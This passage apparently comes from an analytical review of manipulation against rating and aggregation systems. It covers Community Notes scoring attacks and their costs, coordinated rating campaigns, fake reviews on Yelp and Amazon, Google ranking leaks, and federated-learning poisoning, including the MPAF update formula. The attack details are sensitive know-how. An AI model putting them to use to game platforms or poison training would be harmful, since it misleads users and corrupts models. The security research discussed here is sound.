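An attacker who knows the formula can also raise a note's score with a "not helpful" rating, which hardly anyone would think to try otherwise. When the 100 raters at −0.5 all call a note helpful, its score is 0.35. If one rater at −1 calls the same note *not* helpful, the score rises to about 0.41 and the note passes the threshold. This happens because the model fits a straight line through the ratings, and the score is the line's height at the neutral viewpoint, 0. A low rating at the far left makes the line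 steeper, which raises it at 0.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs $30.50, which covers about $30 for a month of ten accounts with prepaid phone numbers and about 50 cents for the time spent on ten ratings. The estimate excludes the work of building up the accounts' records, though the attacker can reuse the accounts.

The calculation also leaves out X's other protections. X looks for accounts that rate the same notes suspiciously alike, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but the attack already supplies these. In response to the study, X added a check that recalculates each score using only ratings it has requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note. When X asks a random 1% of raters, an attacker needs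 about 100 times as many accounts to be sure that ten of them are asked, which raises the cost to about $3,000.

X published this check along with the rest of the code. It relies on random selection rather than a secret formula, so it follows Kerckhoffs's principle. But Selvam and colleagues don't report how well it works against an attacker who adapts to it.

Their attack would also weaken the alternative that Alimohammadi and colleagues propose, which gives more weight to raters whose ratings the model can predict accurately. This weighting protects honest people who consistently disagree with the majority, but the false accounts would probably earn high weights too, because they choose whatever rating is closest to the model's prediction.

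Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied the opposite aim, keeping helpful notes from appearing. They ran X's open-source code on invented ratings that matched the real data only in the number and mix of ratings. Each simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, some of whom marked down any note that deserved to be published.

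When about 12% of raters marked down all good notes, no good note appeared. The record-based filter failed at the same point because the bad raters had shifted the consensus it uses to judge every rater. In another test, the attackers marked down only good notes with a particular viewpoint. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed all of these notes and left the others unaffected. With polarised raters, attackers making up as few as 5% of raters could suppress nine tenths of the targeted notes.

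The two studies' figures, 20% and ten accounts, are closer than they seem. The simulated notes averaged 92 ratings, so 5% to 20% is about 5 to 18 ratings per note. Truong and colleagues spread their attackers over thousands of notes, while an attacker with one target can use every account on it. They also gave the attackers perfect knowledge of which notes were good, which real people don't have. Even without attackers, the algorithm withheld 30% to 40% of the helpful notes, so when a real note doesn't appear, that is weak evidence of manipulation.

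### Manipulation on the platform itself

People have tried to suppress notes by much simpler means. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. It had posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X, and a note correcting it became visible about three hours after someone proposed it. The channel asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note disappeared. The reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other.

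This kind of appeal requires no knowledge of the formula. But nobody has shown that it caused the note to disappear, because we don't know how many subscribers were eligible to rate notes or how many did so.

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* reports that a group of users worked together during the United Kingdom's 2024 election to remove notes from posts by Conservative Party accounts. Notes disappeared unusually often from 84 posts by the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and others. Indicator thinks this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes, but couldn't establish who was behind it.

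Many notes disappear without any known campaign. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% of them later disappeared. New ratings rose by 39% as soon as a note appeared. Raters who usually agreed with the note's author became more favourable, while those who usually disagreed became less so, especially towards notes that later disappeared.

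Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the ratings that these opponents gave after a note appeared, and the scores of the lost notes rose substantially. They conclude that polarised or strategic rating is a more likely cause of the losses than poor notes. This test is weaker than it looks, because removing the ratings of people who tend to dislike a note will usually raise its score, whether or not their objections are fair. Some notes may also have crossed the threshold by luck and dropped back as more ratings came in. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish partisan disagreement from coordinated manipulation.

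X has also responded to coordinated ratings. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that ratings with unusual correlations no longer help a note become visible, and explains that the system now treats coordinated ratings as if they came from one person. That should make a small group of copied accounts less effective, but a thousand Telegram subscribers with different rating histories may not look correlated at all.

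Community Notes has also changed since these studies collected their data. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight automated contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. A network trained on human-written notes might predict the ratings of automated notes more or less accurately than those of human-written ones.

### Secret rules at Yelp, Amazon and Google

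Review sites and search engines disclose some of the factors they use but not how much each one counts. Yelp sorts reviews into "recommended" and "not recommended" and leaves the second group out of a business's star rating. It says the factors its software uses include the quality and reliability of a review and how active the reviewer is. Amazon says its star ratings are not simple averages, and that the factors its models use include how recent a review is and whether the reviewer bought the product.

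Yelp lets visitors read the reviews it doesn't recommend, so outsiders can study what its filter rejects. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, trained classifiers to reproduce the filter's decisions. The classifiers predicted about 68% of the decisions correctly from the wording of reviews alone, where guessing would give 50%. They did much better when given the reviewer's behaviour, such as how many reviews someone wrote in a day. Yelp kept its formula secret, but anyone trying to get past the filter could learn that natural-looking account behaviour matters more than the wording of reviews.

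Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, found that Yelp had filtered out about 16% of restaurant reviews, and they used these as a stand-in for fraud. An audit of this kind can't show how many fake reviews Yelp misses, because fakes that got past the filter aren't among the filtered reviews.

In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) identified products from Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, then tracked those products over time. In a typical deal, the reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the money back from the seller. The purchase is real, so a check for verified purchases doesn't catch the review. Ratings and sales rose while sellers were buying reviews. Amazon eventually deleted many of the reviews, but on average only after more than 100 days.

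These sellers didn't have Amazon's formula. They succeeded by imitating satisfied customers, much as the simulated cheats in Kerr and Cohen's markets succeeded without knowing which trust system they faced. We can't tell from the study how much more the sellers would have achieved with the formula, or how many others the secrecy deterred.

Google's ranking rules became partly public by accident. In May 2024, search consultants Rand Fishkin and Mike King published analyses of about 2,500 pages of leaked internal documentation, which listed some 14,000 attributes that Google's systems could store. These included records of users' clicks and a measure of a whole site's authority. For years, Google's representatives had played down the role of both. The company confirmed that the documents were real but warned against drawing conclusions from outdated or incomplete information.

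The leak listed possible ranking factors without their weights, and didn't show which ones Google was using at the time. It gave outsiders partial knowledge of the system, making them gray-box rather than black-box attackers. It is hard to measure the value of secrecy from the leak, because Google changes its ranking often and any rise in manipulation afterwards could have had many other causes.

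Manipulation was common before the leak. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) followed the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews over a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimised for search engines, contain more affiliate links and show signs of lower-quality text. Google's updates reduced the spam only temporarily. Website owners can check their own ranking every day, so they can learn what works by trial and error.

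Counts of known incidents on open and secret platforms are not comparable. Researchers can download every rating on Community Notes and look for coordinated groups, whereas on Amazon they had to find the sellers' recruitment adverts. Community Notes may look more heavily manipulated simply because outsiders can examine it.

### How many malicious clients a real system has

In federated learning, the main dispute about realism is over what share of clients is malicious. Khan and colleagues describe 20% as a common benchmark in experiments. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that this is far too high for systems in use. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs one of the largest federated learning systems.

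Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that attackers could realistically control at most 0.1% of devices if they tamper with training data, and 0.01% if they write false updates directly. The second figure is lower because the attacker has to take control of the software on each phone. In a system with a million phones, these limits are 1,000 and 100 devices, while a typical experiment assumes a share equivalent to 200,000. They found that attacks within these limits did little harm to a model's overall accuracy if the server used even a simple defence that needed few resources.

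*Norm bounding* is one such defence. The server sets a maximum length τ, shortens any update that exceeds it and averages the results. If one of the 1,000 clients in a round is malicious, its update can contribute at most τ/1,000 to the average. With 200 malicious clients, the limit is τ/5. An attacker can reach either limit without knowing anything about the honest updates, and further knowledge doesn't raise it.

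If the server doesn't limit the length of updates, even a small share of attackers is a threat, because a single client can send an enormous update. Mozaffari and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the plain average was the only aggregation rule in practical use. If an operator uses it without any other check, the attacker only has to wait for the server to select one malicious client. When 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50 clients per round, this happens about once in 20 rounds.

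The realistic share also depends on whether the attacker has compromised real devices or invented fake ones, which are cheaper but hold no real data. Fake clients can do harm even so. In MPAF, an attack by Cao and colleagues that Mozaffari and colleagues describe, the attacker picks a random, useless model θ′. In every round, each fake client sends

λ × (θ′ − θ)

where θ is the current global model and λ is a large number. This pulls the global model towards the useless one, and the attacker needs to know only θ, which the server sends to every client it selects.

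Mozaffari and colleagues accept that well-protected systems such as Gboard or Apple's Siri can keep fake clients out, but argue that many future applications won't have such protection. They give security cameras and home routers as examples, because criminals already sell access to large numbers of infected ones. This is a reasonable objection to applying one low figure everywhere, though it is based on what attackers could do rather than on a count of actual attacks.

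The low figures also don't apply to training among organisations. Khan and colleagues note that such systems have at most about 100 members, such as banks or hospitals, and that all of them take part in every round. If one hospital in a group of ten is compromised, 10% of the participants in every round are compromised.

For phones, later experiments mostly support the low estimate of the danger. In Khan and colleagues' test on Stack Overflow users, an attack with less than 2% of clients had no measurable effect. XFED seriously damaged several defences with 5% of clients, but 5% is 50 times the higher of the two limits in *Back to the Drawing Board*. These results concern attacks on a model's overall accuracy. An attacker who wants the model to make a mistake on one particular kind of input may need fewer clients, which *Back to the Drawing Board* was not designed to measure.

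An attacker with so few clients would also know less than the attackers in most experiments, because it would have little data to estimate the honest updates from. The laboratory figures for attackers who know only the rule are therefore probably too high for a large phone network.

None of these studies reports an attack on a deployed federated system. Attacks may be rare, or outsiders may be unable to detect them because operators don't publish the updates they receive. By contrast, researchers found the campaign against notes on Conservative posts in public rating data.
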